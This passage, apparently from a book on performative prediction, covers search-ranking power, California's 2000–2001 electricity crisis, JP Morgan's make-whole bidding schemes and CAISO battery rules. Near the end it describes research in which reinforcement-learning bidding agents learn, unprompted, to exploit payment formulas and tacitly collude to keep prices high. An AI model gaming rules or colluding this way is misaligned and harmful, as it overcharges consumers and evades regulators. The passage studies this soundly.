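Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways a firm can reduce its error. It can learn by fitting the data it has, or steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, as the exaggerating video service did. They prove that steering can reduce the average loss by at most 4LP compared with ordinary training on existing data. A firm with very little power, which they compare to a price taker, therefore loses almost nothing by treating the data as fixed.

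Competition can remove this power. In one of their models, two firms offer interchangeable services, and neither has any power in equilibrium because users can switch to the other. In another, users are spread evenly over many firms with the same goal. As the number of firms grows, the outcome approaches a stable point, but if the firms collude, it moves to an optimal point, which can be arbitrarily far from the stable one. In the battery example, many price-taking owners together reach 5 gigawatts, a stable point, while a single owner stops at 2.5 gigawatts, its optimal point.

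### The online-search experiment

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in a prominent box. *An engine not a camera*, by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, measured how much such changes affect where people click.

Eighty-five recruited participants installed a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and several altered ones. Some altered pages swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search itself. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, almost all of them on Google.

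On the normal page, the top result received 43 per cent of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, its share fell to 24 per cent, and when it swapped with the third, to about 16 per cent. The effect was larger on the 3.2 per cent of searches that normally show a shopping box. Compared with a page without boxes or advertisements, adding both and moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

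Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also apply this to a rival service. If 80 per cent of the service's visitors arrive from Google, and 70 per cent of those click while it is among the top two results, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the service's traffic.

In every arrangement tested, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable. An engine that ranked results by clicks would keep its existing order, even if that order was wrong to begin with. Clicks did reflect quality to some extent, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there. But an engineer would need to swap the results to see this, since clicks on the normal page depend on both a result's quality and its position.

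The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, not a random sample of users. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what a person does in the next. That is plausible for small, occasional swaps, but a permanent change for all users could make them trust the top result less, or lead websites to redesign their pages. The long-run effect on clicks could then be larger or smaller than the measured effect.

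Performative power is a maximum over everything a firm could do, so an experiment with a few arrangements gives only a lower bound. That is enough for a competition authority that has to show a firm has at least a certain amount of power. An engineer verifying a policy needs an upper bound on how far people could move in response to it. Trials of a few actions can't provide one without an assumption, such as a known ε, about the untried actions.

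## How electricity sellers exploited California's market rules in 2000–2001

Unlike the volunteers in the online-search experiment, who had nothing to gain from studying how Google ranks its results, electricity sellers in California had a lot to gain from studying the rules of their market. The state opened the market to competition in April 1998, and it seemed to work well for two years. In the summer of 2000, average prices rose to several times their earlier level. Blackouts followed in the winter, and one of the state's three large utilities went bankrupt.

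Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power in the United States, investigated for a year and published their conclusions in the *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003). By then, economists and the grid operator had made their own estimates of how much sellers had gained and where the gains came from.

### The Power Exchange and the real-time market

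When the market opened, the three utilities were selling most of their gas-fired power stations to independent companies. The utilities had to buy their electricity through an auction called the Power Exchange, and sell the output of their remaining plants there too. Each day, sellers offered power and buyers bid for it for each hour of the following day. The auction's market-clearing rule, the published procedure that turns bids into prices, quantities and payments, set one price for each hour where supply met demand. Every successful seller received that price, even if it had offered to sell for less.

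Demand never exactly matches the forecast, so the grid operator, CAISO, ran a second auction on the day of delivery to cover the difference. This real-time market had a price cap, which fell from $750 per megawatt-hour in June 2000 to $500 in July and $250 in August. Buyers wouldn't pay more than the real-time cap a day ahead, so it also limited prices on the Power Exchange.

Most households and businesses paid retail rates that the state had frozen. While wholesale power was cheap, the utilities kept the difference to pay off old investments. Once wholesale power cost more than the frozen rates, the utilities lost money on every unit they sold, but their customers still had no reason to use less.

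### How one firm can set the price

Suppose demand in one hour is 45 gigawatts at any price because of the frozen rates. One firm owns 5 gigawatts of plants that cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run. Many small rivals, all price takers, own another 42 gigawatts that cost $60. The price cap is $250.

If the firm offers its power at cost, it sells all 5 gigawatts, the rivals sell the other 40, and the rivals' offers set the price at $60. But the rivals can't supply more than 42 gigawatts, so buyers need 3 from the firm whatever price it asks. If it asks for $250, it sells only those 3 gigawatts, but the price of all the power rises to $250.

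| Per hour | Firm offers at cost | Firm offers at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour | $60 | $250 |
| Firm's sales | 5 GW | 3 GW |
| Firm's profit | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Rivals' profit | $0 | $7.98 million |
| Buyers' total payment | $2.7 million | $11.25 million |

Each hour, the firm gains $550,000 and buyers pay $8.55 million more. Nearly all the extra money goes to the rivals, who did nothing unusual. The remaining $20,000 is wasted, because 2 gigawatts of power that cost $60 per megawatt-hour to generate have replaced power that would have cost $50.

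Economists call this economic withholding. A firm can get the same result by shutting plants down, which is called physical withholding. Any large seller moves the price, as the batteries did earlier, but this firm chooses its bid in order to move it. Asking for $250 is its best response, the action that serves it best given the auction's rules and what the others do.

The firm owns about 11 per cent of the capacity, which would not normally worry a competition authority. In July 1999 AES, the largest of the independent gas-plant owners, had about 9 per cent of the capacity on CAISO's grid, according to Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*. They point out that market shares are a poor guide to market power in electricity, because storage is very expensive, customers hardly respond to the price,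 and plants can't produce more than their capacity.

The tightness of the market matters much more. If demand were 42 gigawatts or less, the rivals could meet it alone, and the firm would sell nothing by bidding $250. At 42.25 gigawatts, the firm would sell 250 megawatts at the cap and earn $50,000, the same as it would by offering at cost. Above that level of demand, it would earn more by withholding.

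Suppose an engineer had verified this auction with a fixed model in which every plant offers its power at cost. The engineer would have proved that the price never exceeds $60 while demand is below 47 gigawatts. If a seller instead makes its most profitable offer, that guarantee fails above 42.25 gigawatts. Tests in hours of lower demand wouldn't reveal this, because the seller does offer its power at cost then.

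### A price-taking benchmark

Borenstein and colleagues estimated what California's power would have cost if every seller had been a price taker. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they took total demand and subtracted imports and the output of nuclear, wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal plants. The state's fossil-fuel plants, nearly all gas-fired, had to supply the rest.

Regulators had collected detailed technical data on these plants before the market opened, so the economists could estimate each plant's running cost from its fuel efficiency, the price of gas, its maintenance and, in part of southern California, the price of pollution permits. They ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive and found the last one needed to meet demand. That plant's running cost is what the market price would have been if every seller had been a price taker.

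Plants also break down at random, so the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times for each hour with different simulated breakdowns and averaged the results. A lower price would have attracted fewer imports. The researchers used importers' bids to estimate the reduction, which was typically about 2.4 per cent.

They then divided what buyers paid into three parts. The first is what the power would have cost price takers to produce. The second, competitive rents, is what cheaper plants earn when a more expensive one sets the price, like the $50,000 in the example. The third is the amount above the price-taking level, which they attribute to market power.

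| June to October | Total spending | Production costs | Competitive rents | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.67 billion | $0.72 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 1999 | $2.04 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.71 billion | $0.38 billion |
| 2000 | $8.98 billion | $2.43 billion | $2.10 billion | $4.45 billion |
| Share of the rise from 1999 to 2000 | 100% | 21% | 20% | 59% |

Spending would have more than doubled between the summers of 1999 and 2000 even if every seller had been a price taker. The benchmark price, which assumes price-taking sellers, averaged $76 per megawatt-hour in August 2000, up from $31 a year earlier, while the actual price that month averaged $166.

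About $350 million of the $4.45 billion was waste, because expensive plants and imports replaced cheaper plants whose owners had withheld output. The rest was a transfer from buyers to sellers.

The gap between prices and the benchmark probably doesn't come from a real cost that the benchmark leaves out, because such a cost should have made prices look too high all year. Between December and April, when demand was low and winter rain had filled the reservoirs, Borenstein and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also calculated that the cost of starting plants up, which they had left out, came to less than 1 per cent of the gas plants' production costs.

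Sellers don't seem to have become more aggressive in 2000 either. For a given level of demand on the state's gas plants, the percentage mark-up was about the same as in the two previous years. But demand on those plants was high more often. In late summer it averaged 10,007 megawatts, up from 5,690 a year earlier, mainly because imports had fallen by almost half. Costs had also nearly tripled, so the same percentage mark-up was worth far more in dollars.

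An engineer who judged the market by its average performance in 1999 would therefore have been too optimistic about 2000, even though sellers used much the same strategy in both years. The 1999 data already showed signs of the problem in the hours when supply was tightest.

The benchmark counts every departure from competitive prices as market power, even those caused by confusion or bad judgment. California's market also had many design flaws at the time, which may have raised prices in other ways. Borenstein and colleagues answer that most of these flaws would have been harmless if firms had acted as price takers instead of using the flaws to move the price. If they are right, testing market rules with price-taking bids will miss most of the rules' flaws.

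All three economists had helped oversee the market. Borenstein sat on the Power Exchange's governing board, and Bushnell and Wolak sat on committees that monitored competition. But they mostly chose assumptions that would understate market power, for example by treating out-of-state suppliers as price takers.

### Circular schedules

The trading company Enron became the best-known name in the crisis. In May 2002 its lawyers gave FERC internal memos that described trading schemes such as Death Star and Fat Boy.

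Death Star exploited how CAISO managed congestion. Companies had to submit advance schedules showing where their power would enter and leave the grid. If the schedules put more power on a line than it could carry, CAISO charged companies for using the line and paid anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction, since opposite flows cancel out. CAISO calculated these flows with a simplified network model in which power follows the scheduled route, but electricity actually spreads across all the connected lines.

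Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts south and companies have scheduled 1,100. A trader schedules 100 megawatts north through California and the same 100 megawatts back south over lines that CAISO doesn't control. The schedule ends where it began, so nobody has to generate any power. In CAISO's model, the flow drops to 1,000 megawatts and the congestion disappears, but the actual flow on the line doesn't change. At a congestion price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the trader collects $3,000 an hour.

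A verifier using CAISO's model would have confirmed that no line was over its limit. Engineers knew the model was a simplification, and its errors might have been tolerable in ordinary use. But the payment rule rewarded traders for finding situations where the model was wrong and creating more of them.

CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) estimates how much companies made this way. Its analysts looked for cases where a company had earned congestion payments on import and export schedules of equal size. They found about $2.8 million of possible circular-schedule revenue for Enron, and $14.4 million for all companies between 1998 and 2002. Coral Power's total, $3.9 million, was higher than Enron's. Only about $484,000 of Enron's total came from the routes called Death Star in its memos.

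The true figures could be higher, because the search missed circles that involved several companies or more than two schedules, or lower, because it included companies that really were moving power through California from one state to another. The analysts checked the transmission records for a sample of schedules, but in many cases, perhaps most, they couldn't tell whether the power was moving in a circle or really passing through the state.

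Even if all $14.4 million came from circular schedules, it is about 0.3 per cent of what market power cost buyers in the summer of 2000 alone. Market power cost them an average of $1.2 million an hour that summer, so twelve hours of it cost as much as several years of circular schedules. Sellers could withhold power by bidding high when supply was tight, without scheduling imaginary power or using secret routes.

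Some of Enron's other schemes made more money. CAISO found that companies had made about $60 million, including $5 million for Enron, by selling reserve capacity a day ahead and buying it back at a lower price an hour ahead. CAISO's rules allowed this, but FERC explains that it became deceptive when the seller had no capacity to offer.

Aside from the revenue at stake, CAISO's operators worried that circular schedules made the grid harder to control. In an emergency, they couldn't cut the import half of a circular schedule without also cutting the export half, which might appear to be relieving another line.

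### Overscheduled load

Buyers also exploited the rules. A utility could lower the price on the Power Exchange by bidding for less power than it needed, then buy the rest in real time for no more than the cap. FERC gives the example of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which served most of northern California. For the hour after noon on 26 August 2000, PG&E expected to need 9,060 megawatts. It offered to buy all of that at prices up to $75, but only half of it at $200. The exchange price was $249.39, so PG&E bought 3,813 megawatts and left more than 5,200 to buy in the real-time market.

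CAISO had designed the real-time market to handle less than 5 per cent of the state's power. When that market ran short, CAISO had to buy power elsewhere at the last minute, often above the cap. The utilities' attempt to save money therefore raised real-time prices and made the grid less reliable.

Enron's Fat Boy scheme was a response to this. CAISO required every schedule to show as much demand as generation. Suppose Enron had 600 megawatts to sell and customers who needed 100. It would report 600 megawatts of demand, 500 of them imaginary, and deliver all 600. CAISO would then pay Enron the real-time price for the extra 500. According to CAISO, Enron routinely overscheduled by 500 to 1,000 megawatts during 2000.

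Enron received whatever real-time price other sellers' bids had produced, so the scheme did not set that price, and it was also risky. According to FERC, real-time prices reached the $750 cap on the weekend of 20 May 2000, while Power Exchange prices were between $40 and $50. Enron and a Canadian company, Powerex, overscheduled heavily that Monday and did well. They did it again on Tuesday, but the real-time price fell to around $200 and the Power Exchange price rose to between $300 and $500, so they would have earned more by selling their power the normal way.

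Robert McCullough, who testified before a California senate committee, argued that overscheduling had hidden power from CAISO and led it to declare emergencies. CAISO rejected this because its operators declare emergencies based on the demand and generation they observe at the time, rather than the schedules. Enron also delivered the power it had scheduled for imaginary customers, which filled part of the gap the utilities had left.

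Reliant, a large generator, told FERC that CAISO had set up an artificial delivery point so that the company could submit a balanced schedule without any customers. FERC criticised CAISO for being complacent about false schedules, but FERC too found no evidence that any of the schemes in the memos had contributed to the blackouts. CAISO attributed the blackouts to a shortage of available power and to limited transmission capacity between southern and northern California.

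### Drought and scarce capacity

The summer of 2000 was one of California's hottest in 106 years of records. A dry winter had also left less water in the rivers of the Pacific Northwest, which normally supplies California with cheap hydroelectric power in summer. According to FERC, the Northwest's hydroelectric output fell by 14 per cent. Old, inefficient gas plants had to run more often to replace the lost power, and they broke down more.

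The plants' costs rose too. Between May and August, the price of a permit to emit a pound of nitrogen oxides went from about $6 to $35. A fairly modern gas plant emits 1 to 1.5 pounds per megawatt-hour, so the increase alone raised the cost of a megawatt-hour by $29 to $44.

The benchmark already allows for much of this because it uses each hour's actual demand, river flows, gas prices and permit prices. But the drought could still have contributed to the other 59 per cent. Suppose that in a wet year the rivals in the withholding example have 46 gigawatts instead of 42.

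| Price when demand is 45 GW | Firm offers at cost | Firm offers at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year, rivals have 46 GW | $60 | $60 |
| Dry year, rivals have 42 GW | $60 | $250 |

The extra $190 requires both the drought and the withholding. Borenstein and colleagues would count all of it as market power, because price takers in the same dry year would have charged $60. FERC instead calls the supply shortfall and a "fatally flawed market design" the root causes of the crisis. The two conclusions are compatible. In the dry year, the example's 47 gigawatts of capacity can still meet the 45 gigawatts of demand, but no longer without the largest seller.

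Some sellers offered another explanation, that power was worth more in neighbouring states, which had no price cap. Exports rose, and FERC thinks they contributed to the scarcity. But California was a net exporter for only seventeen hours in the 29 months that Borenstein and colleagues studied. CAISO also found that prices at the trading points in neighbouring states fell whenever California's cap fell, and concluded that California's high prices were raising its neighbours' prices rather than the reverse.

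### Missing long-term contracts

The state had largely prevented the three utilities from buying power in advance under long-term contracts, which left them exposed to prices in the daily auctions. Such contracts also reduce sellers' incentive to push prices up. Suppose the firm in the dry year has already sold 4 of its 5 gigawatts at a fixed price. If it offers everything at cost, it sells the remaining gigawatt for $60,000 an hour. If it bids at the cap, it generates only 3 gigawatts and has to buy the missing one for $250,000 an hour to honour its contracts. Even after saving $100,000 an hour in running costs, it is $210,000 an hour worse off than if it had offered its power at cost.

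The market-clearing rule, capacity and demand are the same in both cases. An engineer checking whether this auction was safe would therefore need to know what contracts the sellers held, which may not be in the auction's data.

Customers who responded to the price would have helped in a similar way. If a high price had cut demand by about 6 per cent, to below 42.25 gigawatts, withholding would have been unprofitable. But retail rates were frozen, so high wholesale prices did not lead customers to use less electricity.

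In December 2000, FERC lifted the requirement to trade through the Power Exchange, which closed the next month. By then, contracts for future delivery had also become expensive. FERC found that buyers' expectations had followed daily prices. If manipulation had tripled the daily price, it would have raised the price of a contract for delivery one or two years ahead by about half.

### How gas and power prices raised each other

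Gas plants usually set the price of power in California. Suppose the plant that sets it burns 15 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour. When gas rises by $1 per million BTU, that plant needs $15 more per megawatt-hour to cover its fuel, and every seller receives the increase. A newer plant that burns 8 million BTU pays $8 more for its gas and keeps the other $7. Many generators could therefore afford almost any gas price, and some made more money when gas was expensive.

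In the first quarter of 2001, gas cost an average of $15.19 in southern California but only $6.44 at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the main American trading point. A pipeline rupture in August 2000 had reduced deliveries to the state, and companies had entered the winter with little gas in storage. FERC found that traders had pushed the price up further. Five large trading companies admitted that their employees had given false prices or volumes to the publications that calculate gas price indices.

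Reliant bought and sold gas in rapid bursts at Topock, a trading point on the Arizona border, often trading many times as much as it needed. FERC's staff estimated that this raised the price by about $8.54 per million BTU in December 2000, and by $1.69 on average over nine months. For a power plant that burns 10 million BTU per megawatt-hour, the December increase added about $85 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. FERC concluded that the gas and electricity markets were "inextricably linked" and that the problems in each had made the other worse. It could not calculate how much of the high gas price came from genuine scarcity.

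This exposes a weakness in the price-taking benchmark, which takes the price of gas as given and so treats any increase caused by manipulation as a production cost. The study ended in October 2000, before gas prices peaked, so its summer figures are probably roughly correct. The same method would have understated the effect of manipulation the following winter. FERC had made a similar assumption when it based its formula for refunds to California's buyers on published gas prices, and its staff now advised it to stop using those prices.

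### A general ban on gaming

FERC's staff concluded that attempts to manipulate the market would have failed without the supply shortage, the flawed design and the inconsistent rules. They also found that withholding and inflated bids had affected prices. They recommended requiring nine sellers or groups of sellers, including Reliant, Mirant and Enron, to justify their prices from May to October 2000 or give up the profits.

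The legal basis was a clause, in the market's rules since 1998, that defined "gaming" as taking unfair advantage of the rules in ways that harmed consumers and the market's efficiency. The clause mentioned none of Enron's schemes, but FERC's staff argued that it covered most of them, as well as the utilities' underscheduling. The utilities had no profits to give up, because they had aimed to lower the price. Two senior Enron traders pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Reliant's bursts of gas trading did not violate its federal licence to sell gas, because the regulations behind it had no explicit rules about how to trade.

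A broad clause like this lets a regulator act against schemes nobody foresaw, but usually only after buyers have paid. It is also of little use to a verifier, which needs a mathematical definition of "unfair" to check whether a policy complies.

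## Firms and learning algorithms that exploit market rules since California

In 2005, after Enron's schemes, Congress gave FERC broad authority against market manipulation, and FERC wrote a rule that covers deceptive conduct even when it breaks no specific market rule. Even so, in 2010 JP Morgan's power-trading unit began making large profits in California from power stations that lost money at market prices.

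### JP Morgan and make-whole payments

When CAISO schedules a power plant, the market price is sometimes lower than the plant's bid. The owner could then lose money by following the schedule, so CAISO adds a make-whole payment to cover the difference. If a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour and the price is $30, CAISO adds $20. Without these payments, owners would have a reason to bid higher or keep their plants out of the market.

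The payment depends on the owner's bid, which can be more than the plant cost to run. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how JP Morgan used this. When the bank bought Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the rights to several old gas-fired plants in southern California, for which it owed about $170 million a year in rent. The plants typically cost more to run than the $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour that power was selling for. To gain experience before it took control of these plants, JP Morgan rented two other units at Huntington Beach from January 2010. CAISO rarely needed the two units, and they lost money for eight months.

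In September JP Morgan changed its bids. Each unit had to produce at least 91 megawatts when running and could produce about 225. CAISO let owners charge up to twice their estimated cost for the minimum output, so JP Morgan asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour, when its cost was about $45. For everything above the minimum, it bid −$30, the lowest bid allowed, which meant offering to pay CAISO to take the power. Over the unit's full output, the average bid was

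(91 × 90 − 134 × 30) / 225 ≈ $18.50 per megawatt-hour

This was well below the market price, so CAISO's software often scheduled the unit for the next day. On the day itself, JP Morgan offered to buy back the power above the minimum at about 120 per cent of the day-ahead price. CAISO often accepted, and the unit then generated only the expensive 91 megawatts.

The make-whole formula included a factor for the share of scheduled power above the minimum that a unit had generated. At minimum output the factor was zero, which removed most of the effect of the negative bids. The zero factor also let JP Morgan collect the full $90 as a make-whole payment and keep the market revenue for the same power.

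| | One unit on 22 September 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market prices | $34,605 | $7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27 million |

In October 2010 the unit's staff estimated that similar results at all the plants could bring in $1.5 to $2 billion by 2018, after rent. An engineer who tested the payment rule with a fixed model, in which owners bid their actual costs, would have missed the problem, because in that model the payments would only have covered losses.

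### Ten more strategies during the investigation

CAISO noticed the bids in January 2011, according to its *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). When its market monitor phoned to ask about them that spring, the traders said they wanted CAISO to schedule the units and wanted to respond to the real-time market. They didn't mention make-whole payments. On 25 March CAISO asked FERC to change the formula, and FERC approved the change.

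JP Morgan also used other strategies. FERC examined twelve, ten of which the firm began while FERC's staff were already investigating. One worked because CAISO scheduled each day separately and large plants can't stop instantly. Between April and June 2011, JP Morgan bid −$30 per megawatt-hour for the last hours of the day, so its plants were running at midnight. It bid $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next day, and CAISO paid that price while the plants slowed down, although the market price was about $12.

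In 2012 the firm did something similar with units that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. It bid low for the three hours before midnight, and CAISO then often had to keep the units on for another 21 hours at twice their estimated cost.

Some attempts failed. In the Midwest's market, JP Morgan learned that a plant would be running the next evening, then raised the plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to twenty and its price to $1,000. This would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but an operator overrode the software. Another strategy there lost $139,000 in a day because the software blocked the make-whole payments. FERC's staff concluded that JP Morgan had learned, by testing bids and studying the results, to predict how the software would usually respond.

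In July 2013 the firm agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits, $124 million of it to California. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had violated any rules.

Another rule may have saved customers more than the settlement returned to them. It let CAISO pay plants the market price instead of their bids when it needed those particular plants to keep the grid reliable. CAISO says this avoided $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of them from JP Morgan's units. But the firm might have bid differently without the rule, so the true saving is uncertain.

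### How algorithms can learn to keep prices high

JP Morgan's traders found profitable bids partly by trial and error, which is also how reinforcement learning works. If an owner scored an algorithm's bids by each day's profit, the algorithm would try different bids and gradually favour those with higher scores. Under the 2010 rules, the bids in the table would have scored $125,382 in one day, while an idle unit would have scored zero. The algorithm could learn to make such bids without any description of make-whole payments, and its owner might not know where the profit came from. That could make a manipulation case harder to bring, because FERC's rule requires proof of intent or a similar state of mind.

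Several algorithms can also learn to keep prices high together. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors do this without an agreement. Suppose two generators sell power every hour, and each earns €100 if both bid high. One of them can earn €150 by undercutting the other. If its rival responds by bidding low for one hour, the undercutter earns only €40 in that hour, and then both return to high bids. Undercutting therefore gains €50 now and loses €60 an hour later. If a generator values the next hour's profit at δ times this hour's, undercutting pays only when

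50 > 60δ, or δ < 0.83

A generator that cares more about the future than this does better by keeping its bids high.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether learning algorithms would learn such behaviour. They simulated a small grid with four generators, each run by its own algorithm. After every auction, an algorithm received its generator's output and profit and the price at each location, but not its rivals' bids. It chose one number, which set how steeply the generator's asking price rose above its true cost as it sold more. The algorithms weighted each future auction at 0.99 times the one before, and none had instructions to collude.

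The researchers trained the algorithms for 100,000 auctions in each of 18 markets, which differed in demand, how much the generators' costs varied, and whether power lines could become congested. Prices were modestly above the competitive level without congestion and much higher with it, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

High prices don't prove collusion, because a congested line can give one generator the power to raise prices alone, like the firm that withheld output in the Californian example. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three markets that looked suspicious and were stable enough to test, and applied three criteria:

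- **Punishment.** They forced one generator to undercut the others. Under collusion, the others should lower their bids for a while, reduce its profit, and then return to their old bids.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the algorithms with almost no memory or concern for future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn.
- **Temptation.** They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid. Under collusion, this should pay at first but leave the generators worse off once the others respond.

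Two markets with low demand met all three criteria, according to the researchers. A market with medium demand met none, although its prices were also above the competitive level.

The evidence from the short-sightedness test is weaker than this suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected bids to fall, but the bids didn't fall consistently. The researchers counted the result as support because the algorithms stopped punishing undercutting. But an algorithm without a memory can hardly punish earlier undercutting, so the punishment would probably have stopped whatever had kept prices high. The other two tests are more convincing. As the researchers acknowledge, the persistently high bids also suggest that congestion accounts for part of the high prices even in the two markets that met the criteria.

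### From simulated markets to real ones

Learning algorithms have also colluded in pricing experiments on other markets. Calvano and colleagues (2020), cited by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, found that algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In simulations where sellers take turns setting prices, algorithms have settled either on a steady collusive price or on a cycle of prices above the competitive level. In another experiment, algorithms colluded more than people did in some markets with few sellers. These experiments don't show how often algorithms collude when they set prices for real customers.

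The outcome may depend heavily on how researchers build the simulation. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) examines how simulations turn an algorithm's output into a valid bid. Real generators submit a series of quantities at prices that must not fall from one step to the next. Many simulations let an algorithm produce any numbers and then sort or trim them to fit this rule. The algorithm may then learn from the profit on a bid that differs from the one it chose, and training can appear to have settled when it hasn't.

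Xu and colleagues designed a method that produces valid bids directly. To check the result, they held the other generators' strategies fixed and trained a replacement for each generator in turn. In their test network, no generator could increase its profit by more than about 1.3 per cent this way, and the average was about 0.2 per cent. The algorithms had therefore come close to an equilibrium, which a flat training curve alone could not have established. Prices could still be high at that equilibrium, because a large seller's best response can be to raise the price.

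The bids in the collusion study were simpler than real ones. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that this strengthens their finding, because algorithms with more freedom could still use the same collusive bids. But with so many more options, the algorithms might not find those bids.

Training time is another difficulty. In a market with one auction an hour, 100,000 auctions would take more than eleven years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then have learned to respond to simulated rivals. Demand and costs also stayed constant throughout each simulation. In a real market, a lower price might mean that a rival has undercut the others or just that the weather is mild, so it is harder to tell which rival to punish, if any. Finally, although the algorithms bid separately, the software that evaluated their bids during training could use information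 about the whole market, which competing firms wouldn't normally share.

A regulator that suspected collusion would struggle to repeat these tests. It couldn't distinguish the two markets that met the criteria from the one that didn't using price records alone, and few firms would agree to undercut their rivals as an experiment. The regulator would probably need access to the firms' software.

### The dispute over default bids for batteries

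California's rule-writers also try to limit strategic bidding before it happens. When a congested line leaves an area with few possible suppliers, CAISO can replace a seller's bid with an estimate of the seller's costs, called a default bid, or with the competitive price, whichever is higher. CAISO can therefore limit what the seller gains without having to predict its strategy. But if the estimate is too high, the seller can still charge well above its costs.

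A battery's costs are hard to estimate because selling power now means not selling it later. A four-hour battery would ideally sell in the four most expensive hours of the day, so selling at another time means giving up roughly the fourth-highest price. CAISO currently estimates the battery's cost as the higher of that price and the cost of charging and wear, plus 10 per cent.

CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (July 2026) proposed multiplying the fourth-highest price by 1.4, and by 1.4 again in the hours before that price occurs. In its example, the fourth-highest price is $41, between 6 and 7 p.m. The proposal would raise the real-time default bid from $45.10 all day to $80.36 until 6 p.m. and $57.40 afterwards. CAISO would also raise the estimate when recent real-time prices had been higher than day-ahead prices, and set a minimum based on the price of gas.

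CAISO is concerned that a low default bid could empty a battery in the afternoon, leaving nothing for the evening. It took the multiplier of 1.4 and the gas-based minimum from its formula for hydroelectric plants, which also have limited energy to sell, so that the market would treat batteries and hydroelectric plants alike.

In its *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring objected to multiplying the fourth-highest price by up to 1.96 to set a battery's default bid. The monitor argues that this price already represents the most a battery gives up during the day. The cost of selling also falls during the evening peak, as fewer expensive hours remain. At 9 p.m. in CAISO's example, a battery with one hour of charge left can sell for $42 now or $40 an hour later, so selling now costs it about $40 in lost revenue, but its default bid would be $57.40.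 The monitor wants multipliers below 1 in these hours, when sellers are most likely to have local market power.

The higher multiplier could also end too early. In 2024 and 2025 the fourth-highest price occurred most often between 9 and 10 p.m., in about 18 per cent of the monitor's observations. On those days the higher multiplier would apply through most of the evening peak. On other days the fourth-highest price came in the morning, so the multiplier would drop before the hours when batteries most need to save their charge.

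The monitor adds that gas isn't a cost of running a battery, and that any effect gas prices have on a battery's earnings already shows up in electricity prices. In CAISO's example, gas is $1.50 per million BTU, so the proposed minimum is about $18 and makes no difference. At $15.19, the average gas price in southern California in early 2001, the minimum would be about $185.

Some companies want the higher values. AES, which owned the plants that JP Morgan rented, told CAISO in August that it supported the direction of the proposal (CAISO 2026). Two industry associations and several companies, including PG&E, had earlier opposed multipliers below 1, which the state's consumer advocate supported.

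The monitor has the stronger case against multiplying by 1.4 twice. It found little evidence that low default bids were emptying batteries early, and its earlier analysis showed diminishing benefits from multipliers above about 1.3 or 1.4. But its study of timing uses past prices, and a new rule could change future prices. Batteries often set the evening price, so higher default bids could raise the prices from which CAISO calculates later default bids.

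### Rule changes and penalties

JP Morgan used its first strategy for about four months before CAISO noticed it, and for more than six before CAISO asked FERC to change the formula. The change stopped that strategy, but the firm kept finding others until November 2012. The settlement, almost three years after the first bids, recovered money for customers, and the rule changes limited their further losses.

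CAISO extended make-whole payments to batteries, then became concerned that their owners could bid strategically to increase the payments. Proving systematic gaming would have taken a lot of work, according to Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process*, so in November 2024 CAISO asked to change the payment calculation instead.

Almost two years later, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring still considered the payments a problem. If a battery sells evening power a day ahead but then lacks the charge to deliver it, the owner has to buy that power back at the real-time price. Make-whole payments can protect the owner from this cost, which weakens the incentive to keep the battery charged. The monitor wants CAISO to fix the payments before redesigning how batteries bid. CAISO prefers to settle the default bids and bidding rules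 first, and planned a draft final proposal covering both and the payments by the end of 2026.

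## Trading strategies that stop working once many traders use them

JP Morgan's first bidding strategy in California stopped working because CAISO changed a formula. A stock-trading strategy can stop working without any rule change, because other traders have adopted it. The profit may shrink over years as more traders act on the same signal (a pattern in prices or company accounts that helps predict returns). It can also turn into a large loss within days when funds that own the same shares all have to sell at once.

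Traders usually check a strategy with a backtest, which calculates what it would have earned at past prices. A backtest is a fixed model, since past prices can't respond to the new strategy or to anyone who copies it later.

### How traders use up a signal

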